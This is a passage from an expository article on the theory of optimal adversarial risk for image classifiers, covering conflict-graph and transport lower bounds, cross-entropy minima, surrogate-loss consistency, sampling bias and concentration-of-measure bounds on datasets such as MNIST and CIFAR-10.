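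Their curves and those of Dai and colleagues both show that pairs are enough at moderate risks, but the risks at a given budget are not comparable because one study uses 1,000 images in total and the other uses 50,000 or 60,000. More images bring more close pairs, which raises the risk. In the MNIST table, at a budget of 3, the risk rises from 8.8% with 1,000 images per class to 11.0% with about 6,000. García Trillos and García Trillos use an even smaller sample, with 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. These digits include both of the hardest pairs, which pushes the risk up, while the small sample pushes it down.

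### Generating groups as needed

Both algorithms of García Trillos and colleagues list every group up to a chosen size before they solve anything. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (2024) avoids the list. Column generation is a standard technique for linear programs with too many variables to write down, and here each group of images is one variable, or column, of the attacker's program. The method works with a small pool of groups:

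1. Solve the attacker's program using only the groups in the pool. The solution also gives a price q for each image.
2. Take a group that the solution uses and change it slightly at random, for example by swapping one image for another. If the prices in the new group add up to more than 1, adding it can help the attacker, so put it in the pool.
3. When the pool becomes too large, discard old groups that the solution does not use, and return to the first step.

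The method is called genetic because its random changes resemble mutations. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound, because any attack built from the pool is a real attack. But the random search can miss useful groups, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the value is exact.

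## What is the lowest achievable loss when a classifier reports probabilities?

The bounds so far apply to the error rate, but engineers train networks on a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. They do this because the error rate changes only in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability v, its cross-entropy loss on that input is −ln v.

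| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0 | infinite |

Under attack, the loss on a data point is the largest loss at any input within the attacker's budget. With two classes, a classifier that always reports 50–50 probabilities has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 whatever the attacker does, so the lowest achievable loss is never higher than that.

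### The same constraints with a new objective

In 2021 Bhagoji and colleagues found the lowest achievable cross-entropy for any finite two-class dataset. As before, q_v is the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of point v at any input within the attacker's reach, and p_v is the probability of the point itself. The attacker restricts q exactly as it did for the error rate, so only the objective changes:

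minimise −Σ p_v ln q_v subject to q_v between 0 and 1, and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair.

The problem is convex, and some classifier achieves every q that satisfies the constraints.

In the example with six points on a line, setting ε = 0.5 makes points 0 and 1 both conflict with 0.5, and 4 conflict with 3.2. Points 0 and 1 each conflict only with 0.5, so their correct labels get the same probability a, and the correct label of 0.5 gets 1 − a. The sum 2 ln a + ln(1 − a) is largest at a = 2/3. The correct labels of 4 and 3.2 get 1/2 each, and that of 6 gets 1 because it has no conflicts.

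| Point | Class | q for lowest cross-entropy | q for lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3.2 | B | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 |

The lowest achievable cross-entropy is 0.549. The classifier in the last column has the lowest possible error, 1/3, but it gives two correct labels a probability of zero, and even one such zero makes the cross-entropy infinite.

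### What the attacker does

The attacker can force the loss of 0.549 without seeing the classifier. It moves the point at 0 to 0.25 and the point at 1 to 0.75, and it moves the point at 0.5 to each of those positions half the time. Two thirds of the mass at each position belongs to class A. The attacker also moves the points at 3.2 and 4 to 3.6, where the classes are equally common. A classifier does best on the altered data by reporting these shares, which are the values of q in the table.

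An attack that is optimal against the error rate can be too weak against cross-entropy. The attacker could always move 0.5 to 0.25 and leave 1 alone. The lowest achievable error on the altered data would still be 1/3, but the lowest achievable cross-entropy would be only 0.462. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* proves that, conversely, every optimal attack on a surrogate loss is also optimal against the error rate.

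The attacker's view also shows that R*_ε only loosely determines the lowest loss. If the rarer label has a share s of the mass at some input, the lowest error there is s and the lowest cross-entropy is h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s). Because h is concave and is at least 2s ln 2 for s up to 1/2, the lowest overall cross-entropy lies between 2 ln 2 · R*_ε and h(R*_ε). If R*_ε is 10%, it can be anywhere from 0.139 to 0.325.

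Bhagoji and colleagues note that the classifier with the lowest cross-entropy can be turned into one with the lowest error by giving each point its more probable label and assigning all the 50–50 points to the same class. On the six points, the resulting classifier makes two errors, which is the minimum. This works for every two-class dataset because the resulting classifier's error under attack equals the lowest possible error on the altered data, and no classifier can have a lower error under attack than that.

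The lowest value of this program is the graph entropy of the conflict graph, a quantity János Körner introduced in 1973. It is the number of bits per symbol that a code needs if it must distinguish every pair of symbols joined by an edge. One bit is always enough for a two-class conflict graph, since it can record the class, and one bit corresponds to a loss of ln 2. The graph entropy for the six points is 0.79 bits.

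### Guess, test and split

A general convex solver can solve the program, but it is slow with thousands of images. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote a faster algorithm, OptProb, which solves a short series of maximum-flow problems.

OptProb guesses that every point of a class has the same q, equal to that class's share of the probability. To test the guess, it gives each point the weight p_v/q_v, which is the rate at which the objective improves as q_v rises. It then finds the heaviest set of points with no conflicts among them. If this set weighs no more than the total probability of the group, no change can improve the guess. Otherwise the set shows how to split the group in two. On the six points, the algorithm runs as follows:

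1. Each class has half the probability, so the guess is 1/2 everywhere and each point weighs 1/3. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} has no conflicts and weighs 4/3, which is more than 1, so the guess is wrong.
2. The chosen points of A go with the unchosen points of B, giving the group {0, 1, 4, 0.5, 3.2}. The unchosen points of A, of which there are none, go with the chosen point of B, which is 6. Point 6 is alone and gets q = 1.
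3. In the group of five, the guess is 3/5 for A and 2/5 for B. The set {0, 1, 3.2} weighs 0.97, more than the group's probability of 0.83. The group splits into {0, 1, 0.5} and {4, 3.2}.
4. The guesses are now 2/3 and 1/3 in the first group and 1/2 each in the second. Both pass the test, and the algorithm stops.

In the worst case, each split removes a single point, so there can be as many rounds as points. In practice, OptProb was up to 3,000 times faster than CVXOPT, a general-purpose solver. On CIFAR-10, CVXOPT did not finish within 10,000 seconds at any ℓ2 budget above 5.6.

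### Values for images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest achievable loss for classes 3 and 7 against an ℓ2 attacker. It rises above zero at the budgets given earlier and approaches 0.693 as the budget grows. The curves for classes 1 and 9 and for classes 2 and 8 have the same shape but different values.

On Fashion-MNIST, the lowest loss is 0.305 at a budget of 4.6 and 0.401 at a budget of 5.0. A loss of 0.401 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 67% for the correct label. The inequalities above imply that R*_ε for these images is between 9% and 22% at a budget of 4.6 and between 14% and 29% at 5.0.

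### Gaussian classes

For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ, the attack that maximises the error also maximises the cross-entropy, so the earlier split of the mean into an erased part z and a remainder μ − z of length α still applies. If class 1 has probability π, the best classifier gives it the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀx + c))), with w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z) and c = ln(π/(1 − π)).

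When the classes are equally likely, c is zero and the lowest loss is

E[ln(1 + e^(−T))], where T is Gaussian with mean 2α² and standard deviation 2α.

When they are not, c is added to T for class 1 and subtracted from it for class −1.

These formulas come from the paper's appendix. The main text states them with sign errors and without c. For one-dimensional classes with means −1 and 1, standard deviation 1 and no attacker, the printed formula gives a lowest loss of 2.36, which is impossible because a 50–50 answer achieves 0.693. The corrected values are:

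| Budget ε | Lowest error | Lowest cross-entropy | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0.356 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.582 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

As ε grows, the classifier that minimises cross-entropy gradually becomes less confident, whereas the classifier that minimises error switches abruptly at ε = 1. At x = 1, the cross-entropy classifier gives class 1 a probability of 88% with no attacker, 73% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 1. When a rare class has probability 0.2 and ε = 0.5, its reported probability crosses one half at x = 1.39, which is also the best robust threshold for the error rate.

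### More classes and other losses

García Trillos and García Trillos extended the theory to any number of classes and to every loss that is convex in the reported probabilities. One family of losses connects the error rate to cross-entropy:

loss_r(v) = (1 − v^(1−r)) / (1 − r).

The paper writes α for the parameter r. At r = 0 the loss is 1 − v, the error rate of a soft classifier, and as r approaches 1 it becomes −ln v. For a finite dataset, the lowest loss is the minimum of Σ p_v · loss_r(q_v) under the constraints of the conflict hypergraph, which require the q values of any group of points with a common input to add up to at most 1.

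Economists know this as a fair packing problem. The q values are incomes, each group has a limited sum to share, and r measures how much society dislikes inequality. At r = 0 only the total counts, so a point may get nothing. For any r above 0, every data point gets something, because the loss falls infinitely steeply as v rises from zero. The results for the six points are:

| r | q for points 0 and 1 | q for point 0.5 | Lowest loss | Loss of a 50–50 answer |
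|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.586 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.549 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.805 | 1 |

The best classifier reports the true class shares in the altered data, two to one here, only at r = 1. It overstates the majority's share when r is smaller and understates it when r is larger. García Trillos and García Trillos also treat the quadratic loss, the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the answer that gives the correct label probability 1. Reporting the true shares minimizes this loss too, and on the six points it leads to the same q values as cross-entropy. With more than two classes, the quadratic loss also depends on how the classifier spreads probability over the wrong labels, so a simple limit on the sum of the q values is no longer enough.

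The general theorem replaces that limit with a condition on target losses, one for each data point. The targets are achievable if, for every group of points that the attacker can move to one input and every mixture of their labels, the average target, weighted by that mixture, is at least the lowest expected loss on the mixture. For cross-entropy and an attacker with a budget, the condition becomes that the sum of e^(−target) over each group is at most 1.

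The paper also rewrites the attacker's problem, which for the error rate was to cover all the altered classes μ̃_i with a distribution λ of the smallest possible mass. For cross-entropy, λ no longer has to cover them. The attacker instead pays a Kullback–Leibler penalty, a measure of how far each class departs from λ, and the lowest loss is

1 − min [ λ(X) + Σ KL(μ̃_i | λ) ].

The best λ is the sum of the altered classes, and the formula then gives the uncertainty that remains about the label once the altered input is known. For other values of r, Tsallis relative entropy replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

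García Trillos and García Trillos solved the finite program with CVXOPT. The solver converged much faster when started from a slightly perturbed solution for a smaller r, and they suggest specialised fair-packing algorithms for larger problems. In a test with three classes of 20 points each in the plane, the loss rose with both the budget and r. At large budgets it reached the loss of a uniform guess, which is ln 3 = 1.10 for cross-entropy. The best classifiers for error and for cross-entropy differed by more than 0.1 only at points near the boundaries between classes, where the cross-entropy classifier gave more weight to a point's own label.

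The experiments also used 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with r set to 0, 0.75 and 1 and groups of up to two or three images. At large ℓ∞ budgets, the solver did not converge for cross-entropy (r = 1) within its iteration limit. The bound for r = 0.75 is useful there because the loss grows with r for every v, which makes it a valid bound for cross-entropy too, and a tighter one than the bound from the error rate (r = 0). For four equally likely classes, the bound can rise to 0.75 at r = 0, 1.17 at r = 0.75 and 1.39 for cross-entropy.

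Allowing groups of three instead of two made little difference at small budgets, but leaving out larger groups can loosen the bound more for cross-entropy than for the error rate. Suppose three points from different classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the attacker can move all three to one input. Pairs alone give the exact lowest error, 40%. For cross-entropy, pairs give a bound of 0.673, while the true minimum is 0.950. A cross-entropy bound from pairs can never exceed ln 2, however many classes there are. Dai and colleagues found that triples did not change the CIFAR-10 bound, but they tested only the error rate, so their result does not show that pairs are enough for cross-entropy.

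### When the lowest loss brings the lowest error

Adversarial training lowers a surrogate loss in the hope of also lowering the error. A loss is consistent if any sequence of classifiers whose loss approaches its minimum also has an error that approaches its minimum. Cross-entropy and most other convex losses are consistent when there is no attacker. However, *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proved that, under attack, no convex loss that depends only on a score for the correct label is consistent for every distribution.

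In the six-point example, the attacker can move both 4 and 3.2 to any place between 3.5 and 3.7, where the best cross-entropy answer is 50–50. Suppose a classifier gives class A a probability of 50.1% at 3.6 and 49.9% elsewhere in that interval, and is optimal everywhere else. Its cross-entropy is within 0.001 of the minimum, but the attacker can make it misclassify both 4 and 3.2, so it makes three errors on the six points instead of two. Moving the probabilities closer to 50% brings the loss closer to its minimum without removing the extra error.

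*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε. A classifier that reports a probability just above one half at the centre and just below one half everywhere else has nearly the lowest possible adversarial loss, but its adversarial error is 100%, compared with 50% for a constant answer.

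The same paper identifies exactly which losses avoid this. Write φ(t) for the loss when the score for the correct label is t, with a positive score meaning a correct answer. The loss is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if some t satisfies

½ [φ(t) + φ(−t)] < φ(0).

When the two labels are equally likely, committing to either one must give a lower expected loss than staying undecided with a score of 0. A convex loss can't satisfy this, because the average of its values at t and −t is never below its value at 0. The ramp loss, which is 1 for negative scores, then falls in a straight line to 0 and stays there, does satisfy it. So does a sigmoid shifted to the right. Both lack the convexity that makes cross-entropy convenient to optimise.

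Most distributions don't behave like these counterexamples. Frank proved that if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker stays consistent under attack on that distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. When it is unique, ties between the altered classes have probability zero, so the classifier's scores must move away from zero almost everywhere, and their signs settle. If ties have positive probability, the scores there can approach zero with any pattern of signs, including patterns that no optimal classifier has.

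For the Gaussians with means −1 and 1, cross-entropy is therefore consistent at every budget below 1 and inconsistent at budgets of 1 or more. At ε = 1.5, a classifier can have a loss close to the minimum of 0.693 and an error of 65%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always predicts the same class. One such classifier gives class 1 a probability very slightly above 1/2 at the single point x = 1 and very slightly below 1/2 everywhere else. For Gaussians with the same mean and different variances, Frank finds that a convex loss is consistent at every budget.

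Where the optimal adversarial risk is zero, consistency holds even without a density. Every misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the error under attack is at most the loss divided by ln 2. At the usual budgets, where no training images of different classes conflict, a network with an average worst-case loss of 0.01 on those images misclassifies at most about 1.4% of them under attack.

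When the minimum is not zero, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives a rate if the label probabilities under some optimal attack stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2. For example, suppose the data are uniform on two intervals at least 2ε apart, and class 1 has probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. The excess error is then at most 20 times the excess cross-entropy, compared with 7.6 times in the bound without an attacker. The factor of 20 may not be the smallest possible. If the gap closes, this becomes the earlier uniform example, where the best robust classifier is never unique, so consistency fails at every positive budget.

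Frank leaves the case of three or more classes open. All these theorems also concern the minimum over every measurable function, which a particular network may be unable to approach. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) argues that consistency over all functions is not relevant when a learner chooses from a restricted set. It cites 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio, in which losses consistent only for the restricted set performed significantly better than a loss consistent over all functions.

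## Does a bound computed from a sample hold for the underlying distribution?

The sample bound is a lower bound on every classifier's adversarial error on the images in the sample. For new images, the relevant bound is the population optimum, which is the optimal adversarial risk for the distribution that produced the sample. On average, the sample bound is no larger than the population optimum, but it can be much smaller. It can be zero even when the population optimum is 50%.

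### Too low on average

Let R_S(f) be the adversarial risk of a classifier f on a random sample S. The sample bound is the smallest such risk, so for every f

sample bound ≤ R_S(f).

Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the right side into R_ε(f), so the average sample bound is at most R_ε(f) for every f, and therefore at most R*_ε. The average can be lower than R*_ε because the best classifier for a sample fits accidental features of that sample, such as a gap between two classes that more images would fill. The argument works for any number of classes and for truncated bounds, which are lower still.

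The same reasoning explains why Bhagoji and colleagues saw the bound rise as they added images. A classifier's risk on 5,000 images is the average of its risks on all subsets of 2,000, so the bound for all 5,000 images is at least the average bound for those subsets.

A single sample can still overshoot the population optimum by chance, but only slightly. Let f be a best classifier for the population. Its risk on N independent images is an average of N numbers between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

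P[ sample bound > R*_ε + t ] ≤ exp(−2Nt²).

With 10,000 images, subtracting 1.2 percentage points from the sample bound gives a lower limit on the population optimum with 95% confidence. This correction does not depend on the dimension of the data. For example, Dai and colleagues computed an optimal risk of 11.0% for the digits 1, 4 and 7, using about 18,800 training images and an ℓ2 budget of 3. If those images are independent draws, then with 95% confidence no classifier can have a risk below 10.1% at that budget on new digits of the same kind. That limit is above the 8.8% optimal risk they computed with 1,000 images per class.

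### How a sample hides an overlap

Nothing comparable holds in the other direction. Suppose two equally likely classes have the same distribution, spread evenly over 100 points that are too far apart for the attacker to move an image from one to another. No classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, even without an attacker. But in a sample, two images from different classes conflict only if they share a point, so a small sample can give a lower bound on error well below 50%.

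| Images per class | Average sample bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 47% |
| Population optimum | 50% |

The sample must contain several points in most regions before the bound comes close to its value for the underlying distribution. In high dimensions the number of regions is enormous, since a grid with only two positions per coordinate has 2^784 cells for an MNIST image.

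Harel and Mannor (2012), in *The Perturbed Variation*, prove that the bound computed from a sample can stay far below the population optimum even when the sample is very large. In one theorem, both classes are uniform on the same sphere of radius 1, so the population optimum is 50%. When the dimension is 100 and the budget is 0.25, the sample bound is, with 99% probability, below 25% for every sample size from 37 to about 10^18 points per class. The bound is low because two random points on the sphere are almost always nearly at right angles, and so about 1.41 apart, while the attacker can close a gap of at most 0.5 by moving each point 0.25.

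Let p be the probability that a random image of one class conflicts with a random image of the other. A sample of n images per class has n²p conflicts on average, and the largest matching has at most as many pairs as there are conflicts. The average sample bound is therefore at most np/2, so it stays near zero until n is on the order of 1/p. The population optimum does not depend on p in this way, because the optimal coupling pairs each point with a nearby one, and independent draws rarely produce such pairs.

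For two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means 2 apart, the optimal population risk against an ℓ2 attacker is 15.9% at ε = 0 and 50% at ε = 1. But two random points from different classes are typically about 14 apart, and the probability that they lie within 2 of each other is below 10^−64. With 5,000 points per class, the closest pair from different classes is about 9.2 apart, so the sample bound stays at zero until ε reaches about 4.6, even though no classifier can beat guessing on the population from ε = 1 onward.

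Bhagoji and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind for cross-entropy, using Gaussians whose exact lowest loss they knew from their own formula. In 100 dimensions, the sample bounds stayed at zero over a range of budgets where the exact loss was positive. The gap was small in two dimensions and grew with the dimension. They also found that p, unlike the bound, can be estimated well from a small sample, so it can be used to predict what more data would show. If p is 4 in 100 million, even 100,000 images per class will give an average bound of at most 0.2%.

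Repeating the computation on a fresh sample does not reveal the bias. Harel and Mannor prove that the sample value stays close to its own average whatever the dimension, so two samples of the same size will give similar values even when both are far from the true value. The bias, however, can be exponentially slow to disappear. They expect it to shrink faster when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, and they propose a bootstrap correction, which draws new samples from the existing one with replacement. The bootstrap cannot help when the bound is zero, because resampling a set of images without conflicts never creates a conflict. They also suggest projecting the data onto a line, where the sample value converges quickly. For an ℓ2 attacker, however, the optimum on the projected data is the risk of the best classifier that uses only the position along that line, so it is an upper bound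 on R*_ε.

Dohmatob interprets the slow convergence as an obstacle for an attacker who wants to estimate the optimal attack from samples. Benchmarks assume an attacker who can query the classifier, which is an easier position to attack from.

### Budgets at which more data never helps

As the sample grows, the sample bound converges to the population optimum at almost every budget, but there can be exceptions. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly along a vertical line segment, and class 1 along an identical segment exactly 2ε to its right. Under an ℓ2 attack, each point conflicts only with the point directly opposite. The coupling that pairs opposite points puts all its mass on conflicting pairs, so the population optimum is 50%. Two sampled points are never exactly opposite, so the sample bound is zero at every sample size. Harel and Mannor state a convergence theorem for ℓ∞ that covers all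 pairs of distributions with bounded support. Rotating the example by 45 degrees and spacing the segments so that opposite points are again 2ε apart, now in ℓ∞, gives a counterexample to that theorem.

In this example, the sample bound converges to 50% at any slightly larger budget. The problem arises only at budgets where R*_ε jumps, and there are at most countably many of those.

Kim and Kwon give a three-class example of the same fragility. The attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1, meaning that the changes to all coordinates add up to at most 1, and the classes are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker can move all three to the origin, so the optimal risk is 2/3. If the third point is instead at (−1 − 1/n, 0), the attacker can no longer make it meet the others, however large n is, and the optimal risk is 1/3. The risk therefore jumps from 1/3 to 2/3 in the limit. They also prove that the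 risk of the limiting distribution is never below the limit of the risks, so the jump can only be upwards.

The example uses a hand-picked sequence of distributions. Random samples from the three original points would land exactly on those points, so their bound would converge to 2/3. The two line segments show that the bound from random samples can also fail to converge to the bound for the underlying distribution.

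### Adding noise to each image

Pydi and Jog tried to get closer to the population by replacing every image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it. The clouds fill the gaps between images, so the two classes overlap and the bound rises. They compute it with a coupling in two steps:

1. Match the images of the two classes one to one, using the optimal coupling for the images themselves.
2. Within each matched pair, couple the two clouds by the partial shift that is optimal for two Gaussians of equal spread.

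If the clouds have standard deviation σ and the centres of a pair are a distance s apart, the pair on its own has an optimal risk of Q(max(0, s/2 − ε)/σ) against an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε, where Q is the Gaussian tail probability. The average of these risks over all matched pairs is a valid lower bound for the noisy data. For cats against dogs in CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound is 25% with the noise and zero without it.

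The 25% depends on the chosen width of the clouds, σ. Pydi and Jog set σ to half the mean distance between images of the two classes. A pair at exactly the mean distance then has an error of Q(1), or 16%, even without an attacker. On average, a CIFAR-10 image is more than 8 away from even the nearest image of another class, so σ must be at least 4. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so adding noise of that size to each value hides the photograph.

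They conclude that no algorithm can have an adversarial error below 25% on CIFAR-10 at this budget, even when trained with Gaussian noise. This does not follow, because the 25% applies to a classifier tested on the noisy images. Adding noise during training does not change the test images, and for the original images the unsmoothed bound shows that an error-free classifier exists at this budget.

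The first step can also weaken the bound. At a budget of 3, no cat image conflicts with a dog image, so every matching is equally good and the procedure does not favour close pairs. Choosing the matching that maximises the average of Q would give a bound at least as high for the same amount of noise.

A more basic difficulty is that a smoothed bound may be above or below the population optimum, because noise and sampling shift it in opposite directions. Noise can only raise the optimal risk, since anyone with a classifier for noisy images can use it on clean ones by adding the noise first, and the combined classifier is no easier to attack. Sampling lowers the bound, so the plain sample bound is at least known to be low on average.

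### Central limit theorems

In September 2026 Kim and Kwon published the first central limit theorems for the optimal adversarial risk. A central limit theorem describes how an estimate scatters around a fixed value in large samples, which is needed for a confidence interval.

The theorems cover an attacker who incurs a penalty for every move, such as (d/ε)^r, where d is the distance moved and r is greater than 1, rather than the usual attacker with a hard budget. The penalty for a move of length ε is 1, which is the most the attacker can gain by causing an error, so a longer move is never worthwhile. The optimal risk in this model is therefore at most R*_ε, and it can be well below it. For two equally likely points of different classes a distance ε apart, the optimal risk is 25% with r = 2 and 49.9% with r = 10, while R*_ε is 50%.

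Their first theorem concerns the optimal risk of a sample of n labelled images. When n is large, the difference between this value and its own average, multiplied by √n, follows a Gaussian distribution. The variance is that of the optimal prices, which play the part of the q values. The theorem requires:

- a cost that is strictly convex and grows faster than the distance, which excludes powers of the ℓ∞ distance because the ℓ∞ ball has flat faces;
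- a single optimal set of prices, which Kim and Kwon prove for two classes if both have densities and connected supports and the optimal attack leaves some of the data unpaired. For three or more classes it remains an assumption.

In ordinary transport problems, the dual potentials only need to be unique up to a constant added to one class's potentials and subtracted from the other's. That is not enough here, because the number of images from each class varies from sample to sample, so such a constant changes the variance.

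Kim and Kwon call this theorem only partially satisfactory because it is centred on the average sample value and so leaves the bias in place. The bias does not invalidate a lower bound, because the average sample value is at most the population value, which is at most R*_ε. A lower confidence limit for the average sample value is therefore also one for R*_ε. Suppose the sample value is 10% with 10,000 images. The dual potentials lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.9, so their standard deviation is at most 0.3. The standard error is then at most 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% lower limit is about 9.5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 8.8% without the theorem's assumptions and holds at any sample size. The theorem gives no upper limit on R*_ε, which would be needed to show that robust classification is possible.

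The second theorem removes the bias by adding the same noise distribution to the sample and the population. The difference between the two optimal risks, again multiplied by √n, then approaches a Gaussian centered at zero as n grows. The data must not have heavy tails, and the noise density must be smooth enough, with more derivatives in higher dimensions; Gaussian noise qualifies. The rate does not deteriorate with the dimension, but the theorem gives no sample size at which the approximation becomes good. The interval is also for the noisy population, whose optimal risk is at least as high as the original one, so the objection to Pydi and Jog's clouds applies here too. Computing the smoothed value exactly requires solving a transport problem between continuous distributions in thousands of dimensions, and drawing noisy copies of the images instead would bring back the bias.

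Without smoothing, the gap between the sample and population values in Kim and Kwon's model is at most a constant times the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, their upper bound on that distance shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of images, so halving the upper bound takes 2^d times as many images. If the data have a lower intrinsic dimension, that dimension replaces d, but even when it is 20, halving the upper bound takes about a million times as many images.

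### Labels that people disagree on

Sampling also hides the error caused by ambiguous images. Each image in a dataset usually appears once, with one label, so the sample bound at ε = 0 is zero however ambiguous the images are. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) attributes part of the slow progress in certified accuracy, the accuracy that a verifier can prove, to this ambiguity. It cites a relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of the images.

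Certified accuracy can't exceed robust accuracy, and R*_ε is never below the Bayes risk R*_0, so any reliable estimate of the Bayes risk gives an upper limit on certified accuracy at every budget. Suppose a third of the images are ambiguous and one annotator in ten disagrees with the rest on them. If labels follow the annotators' votes, the Bayes risk is 3.3%. The transport bound can include such votes by splitting each image into one weighted copy per label. The copies are at the same point, so they conflict at every budget.

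Votes exist only for images that have been relabelled many times. Other methods estimate the Bayes risk by fitting a generative model, such as a normalizing flow, which turns Gaussian noise into images by reversible steps and so has a known density. This replaces the sampling bias with the model's error, whose direction is unknown.

### Bounds from the shape of the distribution

Another line of work derives lower bounds from concentration of measure. In high dimensions, a set that holds even a small share of a distribution such as a Gaussian often has nearly all of the rest close by. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the precise statement is the isoperimetric inequality. If a classifier errs on a share e of a class with this distribution, then an ℓ2 attacker raises the error on that class to at least

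Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. A classifier with a 1% error is wrong half the time at ε = 2.33σ and 95% of the time at ε = 4σ. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point lies about 55σ from the centre, so these are small moves.

Bhagoji and colleagues describe Dohmatob's 2019 paper and the work of Mahloujifar and colleagues as bounds of this type, which take a classifier's error on unattacked data as given. These bounds give no information when that error is zero. Transport bounds do not have this limitation. For example, two points of different classes that lie 2ε apart are easy to classify perfectly without an attacker, but no classifier does better than 50% on them under attack.

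Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start elsewhere. They assume that a generator turns Gaussian noise into images, and that it is smooth, in that moving the noise by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. Their theorem needs only the share of the data that the classifier assigns to each class. It gives the least share of images whose predicted label the attacker can change by a move of at most ε. Every such image counts as an error under attack, because either the original answer or the changed one is wrong. For a classifier that uses K labels equally often, the theorem gives:

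| Budget ε | K = 2 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25L | 20% | 37% |
| 0.5L | 38% | 63% |
| L | 68% | 89% |
| 2L | 95% | 99.5% |

With more labels, the regions are smaller and a boundary is never far away. With two labels, the bound is exact when moving the noise by t always moves the image by the full Lt and the classifier's boundary is a plane in the space of the noise, though that boundary can be strongly curved in the space of images. With three or more labels, the true share is higher than the bound, because the bound is computed as if each region were everything on one side of a plane, and at most two regions can have that shape.

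These figures assume that the attacker uses only images the generator can produce. An attacker without this restriction does at least as well. A classifier can limit the additional damage by first replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the smallest change that alters the label is then at least half as large as it was under the restricted attack. The factor of two arises for the same reason as the 2ε in the transport cost.

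They also show that attacks carry over between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of the data and no label covers more than 45% of it, one perturbation of size 2L changes both answers on at least 73% of images. The attacker who moves first in the transport theorem achieves something stronger, since one fixed attack keeps every classifier's risk at or above the optimal risk.

Fawzi and colleagues applied their bounds to CIFAR-10 and SVHN and report that the bounds give informative baselines for achievable robustness. These baselines depend on how well the generator matches the real distribution. A generator that is smoother than the real distribution makes every classifier look too fragile, and people value smoothness in generators. Fawzi and colleagues also extend the theory to generators that only approximate the data, with the error measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance.

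Their assumption of a smooth generator also settles in advance the question a transport bound is meant to answer. Such a generator maps the connected space of noise to a connected set of images, so the classes must touch somewhere, and even a classifier that labels every image correctly has a boundary close to much of the data. The classes can be separated only if the generator can jump, and then the theorem gives no useful bound for perturbation budgets smaller than the jump. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if natural images came from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional source of noise, small perturbations would fool people too, so if people are robust to such perturbations, natural images don't come from a generator of that kind.

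Dohmatob's bound from the centres of the classes, ½ − α(ε − m/2), needs neither a classifier's error nor a generator, but it is weak in high dimensions. For the two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, it becomes positive only at a budget of about 11, because a typical point lies 10 from its centre. The sample bound from 5,000 points per class becomes positive at 4.6. The isoperimetric inequality, applied to the threshold halfway between the means, gives the correct 50% at a budget of 1 because it uses the exact shape of the distribution, which is unknown for photographs.

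Distances within a sample of 5,000 points per class cannot show whether the underlying classes overlap. The Gaussian points from different classes were more than 9 apart, yet those classes overlap so much that the Bayes risk is 16%. The training images of different classes in CIFAR-10 are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, but this does not establish that the classes themselves are separated. The evidence that they are distinct is that people label most of the images without difficulty.

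## Why do trained networks fall short of the bound?

The bound for CIFAR-10 is zero at the perturbation budgets that benchmarks use, yet the best trained network still fails on about a quarter of attacked test images. This is partly because training sometimes fails to fit even the training images, and partly because a network that fits them may not be robust on new ones. Only the first is strictly a failure to reach the bound, because the bound limits the error on training images.

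### The gap from 2019 to 2023

Bhagoji and colleagues made the first comparison in 2019, using training images from classes 3 and 7. They adversarially trained a three-layer network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Without an attacker, the networks classified 99.9% of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images correctly and 97% of the CIFAR-10 images. Under an ℓ2 attack, their error was above the bound, and training stopped converging at a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

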